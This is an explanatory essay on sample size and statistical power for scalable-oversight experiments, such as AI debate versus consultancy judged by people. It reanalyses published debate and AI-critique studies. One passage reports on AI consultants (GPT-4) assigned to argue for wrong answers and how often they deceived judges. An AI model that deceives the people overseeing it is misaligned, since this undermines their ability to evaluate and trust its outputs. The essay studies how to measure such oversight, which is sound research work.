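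If debate adds 5 points with weak debaters and 15 with strong ones, its average benefit is 10 points, and the interaction, which is the difference between the two benefits, is also 10 points. Detecting the average benefit takes about 514 judgments, while detecting the interaction takes about 2,040. In simulations by Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004), reported in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials*, a study with 80% power to detect an average effect had only 29% power to detect an interaction of the same size.

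Gelman considers an interaction half the size of the average effect more typical. Here that would mean benefits of 7.5 and 12.5 points, and detecting the interaction would take about 8,200 judgments in total, 16 times as many as detecting the average effect. This is the factor in the title of *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. A study with 80% power for the average effect would have 10% power for this interaction. The factor depends entirely on the assumed pattern, as Gelman acknowledges. If debate adds nothing with weak debaters and 20 points with strong ones, the interaction is twice the average benefit and needs no larger a sample than the average benefit does.

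Studies designed to show that debate works at all are mostly too small to answer questions about when it works. A team interested in debater strength should compare the most different debaters it can, such as a very weak model and a very strong one, because a larger interaction reduces the number of judgments needed far more than any refinement of the analysis.

### Several comparisons in one study

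Testing more than one comparison raises the chance of at least one false positive. With two independent tests at the 5% level, that chance is 9.8% (Vickerstaff, Omar and Ambler, 2019, *Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons*), and with three it is 14.3%. Four protocols allow six pairwise comparisons, which would raise the chance to 26% if they were independent. They are not fully independent, because each protocol appears in three of them, but the chance is still well above 5%.

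The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With two tests, each p-value has to be below 0.025. Khan and colleagues' result for static debate (p = 0.001) would remain significant, but their result for interactive debate (p = 0.048) would not. Michael and colleagues' result with human debaters (p = 0.04) would also lose significance if their GPT-4 comparison counts as a second test.

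Whether Michael and colleagues should have corrected their p-values is debatable. Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, complained that many well-meaning researchers apply these corrections "without fully grasping what is at stake". Leon says the answer depends on what the researchers want to claim. They need the correction if they would declare success when any one of several tests is significant, but not if they require all of them to be significant. The human comparison was plainly the main one for Michael and colleagues, which is a fair argument for not correcting its p-value. That argument is stronger when researchers name the main comparison before seeing the data.

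A team that plans for the correction needs moderately more data. Leon calculates that keeping 80% power for each test takes about 20% more participants with two tests, 30% more with three, and 40% to 50% more with five. To detect a rise from 74% to 84%, a team needs 257 judgments per group with one test, 311 with two, and 396 with six. If the team corrects without collecting more data, its power for each comparison falls from 80% to 71% with two tests and to 57% with six. Vickerstaff and colleagues found that more refined corrections recover only a little power.

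Going from two protocols to four adds about as many judgments as correcting for multiple comparisons does. Comparing two protocols takes 514 judgments in total, and four groups of the same size take 1,028. Correcting for all six comparisons raises that to 1,584. Dropping a protocol of little interest is often the easiest way to gain power.

The table below gives the power of a single comparison at the 5% significance level, again assuming independent judgments, equal groups and 74% accuracy under the weaker protocol.

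| Judgments per group | True gain of 5 points | True gain of 10 points | True gain of 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9% | 24% | 50% |
| 100 | 13% | 42% | 80% |
| 150 | 18% | 57% | 93% |
| 250 | 26% | 79% | 99% |
| 500 | 46% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 1,000 | 75% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

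## Why judges and questions both limit precision

Detecting a rise from 74% to 84% takes 257 judgments per protocol if no judge or question is used twice. Real studies reuse both, so 1,000 judgments from 20 people give less precision than 1,000 independent ones. The size of the loss depends on how much judges differ, and asking the same 20 people more questions doesn't reduce the error that comes from which people happened to sign up.

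### Repeated judgments by the same judge

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in judgments that comes from differences between judges. It is zero if all judges are equally good, and one if each judge is either always right or always wrong. At an average accuracy of 80%, a ρ of 0.05 means judges' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so roughly two thirds of judges are between 71% and 89% accurate.

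If a single judgment has variance σ², the average of m judgments by one judge has variance

ρσ² + (1−ρ)σ²/m = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m−1)ρ]

The second term on the left shrinks as the judge answers more questions, but the first stays the same because it reflects how good this particular judge is. If the judgments were independent, the variance would be σ²/m, so the bracket is the factor by which repetition inflates the variance. This factor is called the design effect. Dividing the number of judgments by the design effect gives the number of independent judgments that would carry the same information.

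With 20 judgments per judge and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so 1,000 judgments from 50 judges are equivalent to about 513 independent ones. If the 1,000 come from 20 judges, with 50 each, the design effect is 3.45 and they are equivalent to only 290.

Suppose these 20 judges are split evenly between debate and consultancy. The simple formula treats this as 500 independent judgments per protocol and gives 97% power to detect a 10-point gain. After the correction, power is about 56%, or closer to 50% with a test that accounts for the small number of judges. Adding questions can't fix this design, because however many judgments each judge makes, J judges never provide the equivalent of more than J/ρ independent judgments. For 10 judges per protocol, that limit is 200. To reach the equivalent of 257 independent judgments with 20 judgments per judge, the study needs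 about 25 judges per protocol.

These results depend heavily on ρ, which researchers usually have to guess. *Human-in-the-Loop Control of Objective Drift in LLM-Assisted Computer Science Education* (2026) assigned whole class sections to different ways of programming with AI and applied the same correction with a ρ of 0.10. At that value, 20 judgments per judge give a design effect of 2.9.

### Judges who work under both protocols

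The correction above is for a between-judge design, in which each judge works under only one protocol. If each judge works under both debate and consultancy, a strong judge raises accuracy in both, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. Applying the design effect to such a study would greatly understate its precision.

The number of judges still limits precision in this design, because debate may help some judges more than others. Suppose the benefit has a standard deviation of 10 points across judges. A study with 20 judges then has a standard error of at least 10/√20, or about 2.2 points, even if each judge answers thousands of questions. This limit depends on how much the benefit varies between judges, which can be small even when they differ widely in skill, or large when their skill is similar.

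### Questions are a sample too

Researchers who compare debate with consultancy on 50 questions about science-fiction stories want to know what would happen on other questions. Clark (1973), in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, made this point about research on language, where the materials are words or sentences.

Suppose a psychologist finds that people remember 20 nouns better than 20 verbs. The usual analysis computed each person's average for the nouns and for the verbs, then tested whether the difference was consistent across people. A significant result meant that new people would probably also remember these nouns better than these verbs. It did not show that people remember nouns in general better than verbs, because a few unusually memorable nouns could have produced the whole difference. Clark argued that researchers who want to generalize to other words have to treat words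 as a random sample, as they do people.

People and words are both random factors, meaning that the ones in the study represent a larger population. They are crossed if every person responds to every word. The conditions the researcher wants to compare form a fixed factor, since debate and consultancy are not a random sample of protocols.

Ignoring one of the random factors can greatly increase the false-positive rate. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments of this kind and found that, in extreme cases, the rate was at least ten times what was intended. A test meant to give false positives 5% of the time would then give them at least half the time. They also found that tests which allow for variation in both people and words are very conservative when words differ little, or when everyone responds to the treatment in much the same way,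 so these tests lose some power.

The noun and verb example is especially bad because each word belongs to only one condition. In an oversight study, the same question can appear under both protocols, with different judges, so its difficulty mostly cancels out of the comparison. But the benefit of debate can still differ between questions. An opponent who can quote a decisive passage may settle one question, while on a question about a character's motives the opponent may only add confusion. If a study happens to use questions on which debate helps more than usual, it will overstate the benefit, and adding judges will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

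### Twenty judges and fifty questions

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give power formulas for many arrangements of people, materials and conditions. One of them suits oversight research well. Every judge answers every question once, half the questions under debate and half under consultancy, and the halves switch between judges. With J judges and Q questions, the formula for the standard error of debate's benefit can be written as

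SE = √(a²/J + b²/Q + 4s²/(JQ))

Here a is the standard deviation of the benefit across judges, b is its standard deviation across questions, and s² is the variance left in a single judgment after accounting for judges and questions. The first term falls only with more judges, the second only with more questions, and the last with the total number of judgments.

Suppose a study has 20 judges and 50 questions, and debate has an average benefit of 10 points, with a standard deviation of 10 points across judges and 20 across questions. The figure for questions is a guess, and implies that debate adds between −10 and +30 points on about two thirds of them. The leftover variance is assumed to be 0.125, which is plausible at accuracies around 80%. The three terms under the square root are then 0.0005, 0.0008 and 0.0005, and the standard error is 4.2 points. The table shows the effect of doubling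 the number of judges, questions, or both.

| Judges | Questions | Judgments | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable effect at 80% power (points) | Power to detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 4.2 | 11.9 | 65% |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 3.6 | 10.1 | 79% |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 3.4 | 9.5 | 84% |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 95% |
| Unlimited | 50 | Unlimited | 2.8 | 7.9 | 94% |

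These figures use a bell-curve approximation and are slightly optimistic for samples this small. Doubling the number of questions helps more than doubling the number of judges, although each requires another 1,000 judgments, because the benefit is assumed to vary more across questions than across judges. If it varied by 10 points across both, doubling the judges would help more because there are fewer of them. As rules of thumb, Judd and colleagues recommend enlarging the sample whose members differ more, or the smaller sample if they differ about equally.

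The last row of the table shows that power levels off below 100% if the number of questions is fixed. With 50 questions the limit is 94%, which does little harm. With 10 questions it is about 35%, so a study with 10,000 judges would still miss a 10-point benefit about two times out of three. Judd and colleagues say this surprises many researchers, who assume that adding participants will eventually give them enough power. In their example, each item appears in only one condition, and the eight items account for 30% of the variance. For an effect of half a standard deviation, their formula gives a limit of roughly 20%.

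Studies often have many participants and few items. Judd and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of research on judging deception, a task close to the one oversight judges face. The average study in that meta-analysis had 80 participants but only 12 people for them to judge.

Giving judges different questions raises power and takes fewer resources than doubling the number of judges or shared questions. Suppose the 20 judges work in five groups of four, and each group has its own 50 questions. The study still has 1,000 judgments, but it now covers 250 questions, and power rises from 65% to about 84%. That is about the same power as 20 judges sharing 100 questions, with half as many judgments. Giving each judge a separate set would raise power only to about 85%, so a few groups provide most of the benefit. However, the researchers have to find 250 good questions, and for live debates the debaters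 have to read more stories.

Repeating a task many times is a poor substitute for adding new tasks, as a coding experiment on AI models shows. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran each of 36 tasks 13 times, and the design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 depending on the model and the outcome. At the upper end, 13 runs of a task gave hardly more information than one. The paper therefore attributes the study's power to its 36 tasks, a number that was not based on a calculation.

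The main experiment by Khan and colleagues was almost the same size as the worked example, with 21 judges and 47 questions. But it split the judgments between four protocols, leaving about 480 for comparing any two. Under the same assumptions, its minimum detectable effect is about 14 points for a single comparison. This makes their seven earlier experiments more valuable, because those used other questions. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that replications in general use new stimuli as well as new participants, and often more of them, so that the quirks of the original set can't reproduce the original result.

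### Mixed-effects models

Planning for both sources of variation is only half the job, since the analysis has to allow for them too. Researchers usually do this with a mixed-effects model, so called because it contains both fixed and random effects. For right-or-wrong judgments, a typical version is

log-odds of a correct judgment = β₀ + β₁ × debate + judge effects + question effects

The variable "debate" is 1 under debate and 0 under consultancy, so β₁ measures the average benefit of debate over consultancy. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of being right to the probability of being wrong, a scale that keeps predicted accuracies between 0% and 100%. Judges and questions each have a random intercept and a random slope. The intercepts account for some judges being generally better and some questions generally easier. The slopes account for differences in how much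 debate helps each judge and how much it helps on each question.

The model assumes that the effects of judges and questions follow bell curves and estimates how wide those curves are, rather than estimating each judge's skill separately. Wider curves for the slopes make the standard error of β₁ larger. The model therefore tests whether the benefit would probably appear with new judges and new questions.

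This kind of analysis is now common in neighboring fields. For example, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), an experiment in which 86 programmers assessed AI-written statements about code, included participant and stimulus effects in all its statistical models.

Leaving out random slopes can make a planned study's power look much higher than it is. *Internet-based language production research with overt articulation* reports an initial calculation that 36 participants would give 80% power, based on a model with only random intercepts and estimates from a laboratory study. The final model also let the effect vary between items. In simulations based on that model, 96 participants gave only 72% power when people responded by pressing a button and 60% when they spoke aloud. Adding items increased power more than adding observations per participant.

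Fitting these models can also fail. The software searches for the values that make the data most probable, but if each judge answers only a few questions, many different values fit almost equally well. If a judge is right 80% of the time and makes five judgments under each protocol, chance alone will make each measured accuracy vary by about 18 points and the difference between the two vary by about 25. A true spread of 10 points in the benefit across judges is very hard to detect under that much noise. The search may then never converge on a best set of values, or it may settle on a spread of exactly zero, which the data do not really support.

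Yes-or-no outcomes add another problem, because a judge who gets everything right has infinite log-odds. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran into convergence failures with models they had planned for an oversight experiment. If each judge makes only one judgment, no model can separate a judge's skill from luck, but that separation is unnecessary because no two judgments come from the same judge.

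The usual response is to simplify the model. Judd and colleagues generally favor including every random effect that the design allows the model to estimate. If the model won't converge, they suggest dropping complicated interactions that probably don't exist. This is reasonable, but the uncertainty about debate's benefit depends on the random slope for debate. Dropping that slope because there is too little data to estimate it amounts to assuming that debate helps everyone equally, and the p-value may then be too small.

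It is better to check before the study whether the design has enough power and whether the planned model can be fitted. Researchers can simulate data with assumed variation between judges and between questions, fit the model, and repeat this many times, counting how often the result is significant and how often the fit fails. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* describes two software packages for such simulations. One of them, mixedpower, lets researchers vary the numbers of participants and items.

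It is hard to know how much variation to assume. According to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), which simulated human evaluations of computer-generated language, published papers rarely report how much raters differ. Even when raters varied little, typical designs could not reliably detect a difference of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Detecting it reliably took ten or more ratings for each of 100 items.

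Psychologists have proposed general targets instead. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, for example 40 people responding to 40 stimuli. Oversight studies measure something other than reaction time and look for effects of a different size, so researchers should not copy that total. The example's balance between people and stimuli is a better guide.

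### How two debate studies handled repeated judgments

Michael and colleagues checked in an appendix whether treating every session as independent had misled them. They had reused debaters as well as stories and questions, because two or three participants usually read each story and the others judged questions about it.

The check on stories and questions compared variances. If some stories were much easier than others, sessions on the same story would tend to have similar outcomes, and the variance within stories would be clearly lower than the overall variance. For human debates, the average variance was 0.15 both within stories and within questions, compared with 0.13 overall. Only one of the seven comparisons across the four conditions showed lower variance within a story or question than overall, and the difference was small (0.19 within stories against 0.20 overall for human consultancies).

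The check is evidence against large differences between questions, but it can't rule out moderate ones. There were only about 1.45 human debates per question, so the within-question estimate rests on the minority of questions that came up more than once. However, spreading the debates over more than 100 questions also limited how much precision could be lost. Even if a fifth of the variation came from questions, a design effect based on 1.45 judgments per question would be only about 1.09.

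Michael and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model in which each judge had a general skill and a separate adjustment for each condition. General skill had a variance of 0.2 on the log-odds scale. A judge one standard deviation above average would be right in about 90% of human debates, and a judge one standard deviation below average would be right in about 79%. This corresponds to a ρ of about 0.025, half the value in the earlier example.

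The adjustment for human consultancy matters more for the comparison, and it had a variance of 0.3. This implies that, among judges who were average at debates, debate would add about 2 points for those one standard deviation to one side and 22 for those one standard deviation to the other. The 10-point spread across judges in the worked example comes from this variance. The estimate is rough because it is based on at most 19 people. The variance for AI consultancy was 2.8, more than nine times as large, but with only 76 sessions it is hard to tell how much of that was real.

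The barely significant adjusted result (p = 0.0487) comes from this model, which had no effects for questions, stories or debaters. Its uncertainty estimate therefore accounts for sampling new judges, but not new questions, stories or debaters. Increasing the standard error by less than 1% would push the p-value above 0.05, and even slight variation between questions could increase it that much. The variance check makes a large correction to the standard error unlikely, but it can't rule out one of 1%.

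The two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues instead used a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which calculates how much each judge's results change between conditions, then tests whether the average change is large compared with the spread of changes across judges. The sample size for this test is the number of judges, so more judgments per judge make each judge's change less noisy but do not increase the sample size.

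Parrish and colleagues report that the payment scheme significantly affected confidence (F(1,12) = 13.2). The 12 is the number of judges minus one, so that analysis included only 13 of the 16 judges. If the analysis of accuracy used the same 13, it had 80% power only to detect an average change of at least 0.85 times the standard deviation of the change across judges.

The size of that effect in percentage points depends on how much the judges' changes varied, which the paper does not report. If the standard deviation of those changes was 10 points, the study could reliably detect a change of 8.5 points or more. The standard deviation was probably not much below 6 points, because chance alone would produce that much variation even if every judge had made 100 judgments with arguments and 100 without. If it was 6 points, the study could reliably detect a change of about 5 points or more. That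 would be enough to detect the 10-point advantage that debate later had over consultancy, but not a benefit of 2 or 3 points.

Keeping all 32 judges from the pilot would have lowered the threshold from 0.85 to about 0.5 standard deviations. Choosing the best half may have reduced the differences between judges, which would also lower the threshold, but it narrowed the population to which the result applies. Because the analysis averaged over questions, its threshold does not account for how the result might change with a different set of questions.

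## How noisy judging and weak test conditions shrink the measured effect

Some judges skim a transcript and guess, and some questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. Errors like these reduce a study's power both by making its result less certain and by making a real benefit look smaller than it is.

### Guesses, wrong answer keys and ceilings

Suppose that a share g of the judgments under each protocol are coin flips. If attentive judges have accuracy p, the measured accuracy is

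(1−g)p + g/2

If a fraction g of judgments are random guesses between two answers, those guesses add g/2 to the accuracy of both protocols. This term cancels when one accuracy is subtracted from the other, so the measured difference is (1−g) times the true one. With 20% guesses, a true benefit of 10 percentage points shrinks to 8. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so it grows by a factor of 1/(1−g)², which here means 56% more judgments.

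Guessing increases the required sample size further if judges are usually right, because it also pulls accuracy toward 50%, where individual judgments vary most. If attentive judges score 74% and 84% under two protocols, replacing 20% of their judgments with guesses lowers these figures to 69.2% and 77.2%. The study then needs 478 judgments per protocol instead of 257, an increase of 86%. A team that collects only 257 because it didn't expect any guesses has 54% power instead of 80%.

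A wrong answer key shrinks the measured difference between protocols twice as much as a judge's guess does. A guess adds nothing to the difference, but a wrong key subtracts from it, because the better protocol leads more judges to the correct answer, which is then scored as a mistake. If a share e of the keys is wrong, the measured difference is (1−2e) times the true one.

Ceiling effects shrink the measured difference in much the same way as guessing. If judges get a share h of the questions right under either protocol, those questions can't show a benefit, and the measured difference is (1−h) times the difference on the rest. The required sample grows less than it does with guessing, because judgments on easy questions hardly vary.

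| Condition | Measured accuracy | Difference | Judgments per protocol for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 74% and 84% | 10 points | 257 |
| 10% guesses, or 5% wrong keys | 71.6% and 80.6% | 9 points | 349 |
| 20% guesses, or 10% wrong keys | 69.2% and 77.2% | 8 points | 478 |
| 40% guesses, or 20% wrong keys | 64.4% and 70.4% | 6 points | 955 |
| 20% of questions too easy | 79.2% and 87.2% | 8 points | 339 |

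Accuracies from earlier studies already include those studies' noise, so a team that plans from them should not allow for the same noise twice.

All this assumes that guessing is equally common under both protocols. Suppose attentive judges are 80% accurate under both, but consultancies are more tiring, so that 30% of judgments there are guesses, compared with 10% in debates. Judges would then appear more accurate with debate (77%) than with consultancy (71%), and a larger sample would only make this false benefit more statistically significant.

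When guessing is equally common in both conditions, it can hide a benefit but can't turn it into a loss. It also can't explain the null result in the single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, whose data are consistent with a benefit of at most about 2 points. To shrink a 10-point benefit to 2 points, 80% of judgments would have to be guesses. Accuracy would then be only 60% even if every other judgment were right, but these judges scored about 70%.

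### Why judges of debates made mistakes

Michael and colleagues reviewed every session between people that ended in a wrong judgment and recorded the causes, often several per session. About 24 of these sessions were debates. In 38% of them (about nine), the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 25% (about six), the judge stopped after one round, and in another 8% (about two), the judge stopped immediately after switching sides. In 13% (about three), the question rested on a false premise or its official answer was plainly wrong.

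Inattention contributed to mistakes in about 6% of all debates and 5% of all consultancies, so this kind of noise probably did not favor either protocol. It contributed to a smaller share of the mistakes in consultancy (20%) than in debate, but judges made more mistakes in consultancy.

If the inattentive judges were effectively guessing at random, about as many guessed right as wrong, and nobody noticed the right guesses. Guesses would then make up 10% to 12% of sessions and shrink the measured benefit by about a ninth. This estimate is rough because a judge who misses the honest side's best argument may do worse than chance, and because the researchers looked for inattention only in sessions they knew had gone wrong.

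Flawed questions probably reduced the measured benefit somewhat more than the guesses did. After each debate, the debaters rated the official answer on a five-point scale. They called it completely ambiguous in 10% of cases and thought it probably or definitely wrong in 3%. The 92.5% limit on accuracy comes from these ratings, with ambiguous answers counted as coin flips. Such questions would reduce a 10-point benefit to 8.4 points by the formulas above. Together with the guesses, they could have reduced a true benefit of about 13 points to the 10 the study measured.

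Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the real limit may be higher than 92.5%, because people can sometimes tell which answer the question writer had in mind even if they disagree with it. The two best judges, both members of the research team, were right in all 36 of their debates. Judges with a true accuracy of 92.5% would have about a 6% chance of doing this, although choosing the best two after seeing the results makes a lucky streak more likely. The other judges were right in about 80% of their debates, so part of the gap between 84% and a perfect score comes from who was judging.

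More careful reading would probably help debate more than consultancy, because no amount of attention reveals a passage that a dishonest consultant never quotes.

### When the true effect is small

Noisy judging makes the measured effect smaller than the true one, and researchers can compensate by collecting more judgments. In a weak test, the true effect is itself small because of how the researchers set up the experiment. A larger sample then gives a more precise estimate of that small effect, but little evidence about how well the protocol would work under better conditions.

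A small expertise gap can shrink the measured effect, as it may have done in the 2022 studies. Poor debaters and a strong comparison protocol can do the same, and both affected Michael and colleagues' GPT-4 sessions. In each round, the two GPT-4 debaters together used an average of 127 of the 500 characters available for new quotations, while human debaters used 362. About 35% of what GPT-4 quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Judges rated GPT-4 debaters 1.6 out of 5 for how well they answered each other, and human debaters 2.5.

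GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges, which made consultancy harder to beat. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 argued for the right answer (74%) than when it argued for the wrong one (87%). With 87 debates and 76 consultancies, the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting a 10-point benefit from debate. But a larger sample would not have fixed the main problem, which was that the debates were poor and GPT-4's deception was easy to detect.

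Researchers can distinguish noise from a weak protocol by adding a condition that is bound to help, such as giving some judges unlimited time with the text. If accuracy hardly improves even then, the judging is too noisy or the questions leave too little room for improvement. If accuracy rises a lot with the text but not with the protocol, noise is not the main explanation for the protocol's small measured effect.

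### Better judges and better questions

Screening can save many judgments. Suppose one judge in five always guesses and an entry test catches all the guessers. The study then needs 257 judgments per protocol instead of 478. Even if researchers count the work of everyone they turn away, the total is about 322, a third less than without the test.

The judges in Khan and colleagues' main experiment had passed a screening. Inattention played a part in 25% of the debates they judged incorrectly, or about 3% of all their debates. That is half the rate in the study by Michael and colleagues, though the two teams may have labelled inattention differently. In another 4% of the incorrectly judged debates, the judge's written explanation showed that they had meant to choose the other answer.

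When a study screens its participants, the result applies only to people who would pass the screening. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, made the opposite choice. It tested AI-written code reviews on contractors from the pool whose ratings train ChatGPT, and accepted that better reviewers surely exist. That choice is sensible if the aim is to find out whether a method would help the people who do this work.

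Selecting good judges can also change the true effect. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave online raters an AI assistant for checking facts. Showing raters only the evidence the assistant had found improved their accuracy at first. As they got better with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and versions of the assistant that pushed them toward a verdict made them less accurate. A study limited to expert raters could have missed a benefit to ordinary raters.

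Training raises a similar problem. Participants already had a lot of practice with human debates when Michael and colleagues began their feedback sessions, so the sessions mostly covered consultancy and judging AI. Judges learned to ask for evidence against the other answer and to make the consultant expand particular quotations. This reduced errors, but it probably also strengthened consultancy, the protocol that debate was compared with.

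Incentives are harder to assess. Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour, so a better score earned them only a higher place on the leaderboard. By their calculation, a judge who was 90% sure should have continued if another round would raise that by as little as 2 percentage points. But judges often stopped, perhaps because the scoring didn't account for the time and effort of another round. The researchers suggest rewarding correct answers more, or requiring another round after the first one and after any change of mind. Requiring another round seems better, since it doesn't depend on how people respond to money. Parrish and colleagues made most of each judge's pay depend on correct answers and still found no benefit from arguments.

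Attention checks, such as a question that anyone who read the transcript could answer, catch people who are not reading. They are less likely to catch a conscientious judge who overlooks one important argument, the kind of inattention that Michael and colleagues describe. OpenAI's reviewers of critiques had to explain their ratings in writing, and a more experienced reviewer checked a random sample, typically 14% of each person's tasks. These measures take more work than attention checks, but they can also detect careless reasoning.

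Better questions would help every judge, but selecting questions on which readers agree is not enough. Michael and colleagues used only questions that every careful reader in the original dataset had answered correctly, and their debaters still doubted 13% of the official answers. A more reliable approach is to have experts locate the errors in advance, as they did for the flawed reasoning collected in *FindTheFlaws* (2025). Researchers can then check whether a judge found the error or chose the right answer for a bad reason.

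Combining several people's judgments also removes some noise. Jain and colleagues collected an average of 5.5 ratings for each of 1,918 statements. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, pooling judges raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%, and debate remained more accurate than consultancy. But each pooled verdict requires several judgments, so pooling is not an efficient way to gain power. It also mainly measures how well a panel would do, rather than an individual judge.

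### Scoring confidence

Right-or-wrong scoring treats a judge who is 51% sure the same as one who is 95% sure. A proper scoring rule, which rewards judges for reporting honest probabilities, takes that difference into account. Michael and colleagues used a logarithmic score, under which judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. The consultancy judges did worse than that on average even though they were right in 74% of sessions, partly because the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

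That penalty makes the score a noisy outcome measure. Suppose judges are always either 60% or 90% sure and are right exactly as often as they say. Debate makes them 90% sure more often, which raises accuracy from 74% to 84%. Detecting this increase takes 257 judgments per protocol with accuracy as the outcome, about 280 with the Brier score (the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth), and about 367 with the logarithmic score, even without its penalty for length. Under these assumptions, both proper scores have less power than accuracy.

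Using the average probability that judges give to the correct answer requires far fewer judgments, only about 92 per protocol. It would be a bad way to pay judges, because they would earn most by claiming to be certain. But researchers can pay judges by a proper scoring rule and still analyze this average.

Confidence alone can raise the average probability that judges assign to the correct answer. If judges are right 74% of the time under two protocols, but say they are 70% sure under one and 95% sure under the other, that average differs by 12 points. This is a realistic worry, because in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, consultancy tended to make judges more confident whether or not they were right. Accuracy is therefore the safer main outcome, and stated probabilities are most useful alongside it. For example, Khan and colleagues found that when they kept only the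 static debate judgments with at least 75% confidence, they retained 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. A developer could act on those answers and send the remaining questions to someone else.

### What studies of AI-written critiques measured

Other researchers have asked people to find flaws in an AI's work instead of choosing between two answers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paid labelers wrote criticisms of summaries, either with eight suggestions from an AI model or with none. Six labelers worked on each question, one for each combination of the three kinds of summary and the two conditions.

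With the suggestions, labelers found about 50% more flaws. Some of the extra criticisms might have been bad ones that labelers accepted, so the researchers also used summaries with a deliberate flaw and asked the writers of those summaries to check the results. Labelers found the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, which suggests roughly 80 to 100 summaries per condition. The number of criticisms that the writers considered valid rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, while the proportion that were valid barely changed (73% without help, 71% with it).

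The difference in valid criticisms was about 3 standard errors, and the difference in finding the intended flaw was about 2.5. By this rough comparison, a study that measured only whether the intended flaw was found would need about a third more summaries to be equally convincing.

Saunders and colleagues first tried a task closer to the debate experiments, in which labelers compared answers and a panel of five unassisted people supplied the correct verdict. Human-written criticisms produced a significant improvement, but model-written ones produced a small improvement that was within the noise. The researchers dropped the task because it needed far more labeling. Their later positive result therefore shows that labelers notice more flaws with help. This effect is easier to detect than better verdicts and does not guarantee them.

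McAleese and colleagues used more detailed ratings to evaluate CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code. Contractors saw four reviews of the same code side by side, without knowing who had written them. They rated each review from 1 to 7 on several criteria, including whether it caught a known bug, missed serious problems or invented false ones. Ratings are more consistent among reviews compared side by side than across separate tasks, and contractors agreed with each other more when the researchers told them about a bug to look for.

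In 60.4% of comparisons, contractors preferred reviews people wrote with CriticGPT's help to reviews people wrote alone. The standard error was about 2.4 points, which implies roughly 400 independent comparisons. The assisted reviews covered more of the serious problems but also contained more trivial or invented ones.

The same team found no significant benefit when the outcome was right-or-wrong. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, and an AI-written critique of each solution helped only slightly. The test may have been weak as well as noisy. The researchers had generated many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart. But they used only one critique per solution, from an early model that often could not find the bug, and recruiting more contractors would not have improved those critiques.

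Outcomes such as confidence and speed can change a lot without showing that people judge better. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) had people review AI answers and then review AI reviews of those answers. On mathematics questions with a small model, people's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 56.3% between these stages. If each stage had 128 judgments, which would fit these percentages, the standard error of the 3-point difference is about 6 points. With a larger model, average confidence in mathematics rose from 2.19 to 3.63, and on a language exam people's time per task fell from 22 minutes to 15.

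The choice of items can matter as much as the choice of outcome. Jain and colleagues had 475 people rate all 1,918 statements, and later gave raters an assistant only for the 280 on which the AI's confidence was lowest. With the AI deciding the other 1,638, accuracy across all the statements was 91.3% when people saw the AI's evidence and 89.3% when they had no help. Because the AI's verdicts were the same in both cases, the 2-point gain implies a gain of about 14 points on the 280 statements that people judged. With separate statements in each group, a study would need about 3,400 judgments per group to detect the 2-point difference, but only about 140 to detect the 14-point difference.

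## What a human judgment costs, and whether AI judges can replace it

Julian Michael estimates that a debate between people takes about two person-hours in total. To detect a rise in accuracy from 74% to 84% with 80% power, a study comparing two protocols needs 257 judgments for each, or about 1,000 person-hours. Using AI debaters removes most of this time. Using AI judges would remove nearly all of the rest, but they often respond to debates differently from people.

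### Where the time goes

Hiding a text from the judge creates a reliable expertise gap, but each judge can use each text only once. Someone who has judged one question about a story knows part of the plot, which may give away the answer to the next question. Michael and colleagues therefore let each participant judge only one question per story and barred anyone who had read a story to debate it from judging it. Khan and colleagues never showed their judges a second question about the same story. This rule and their filters for difficulty and ambiguity left only 200 usable questions for their experiments with people.

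Human debaters also have to read the stories. If reading a story takes half an hour, two debaters spend an hour in total before they write anything. They can then debate five questions about it, each in front of a different judge, which reduces the reading time to 12 minutes per debate, but the five judgments are not independent.

A live debate needs three people to keep responding to one another. Michael and colleagues let participants take their turns at any time, but also asked them to work at set times each week to keep debates moving. They ran pilots in fall 2022 and collected data from February to August 2023, finishing the last of the 413 sessions nearly a year after the first pilots.

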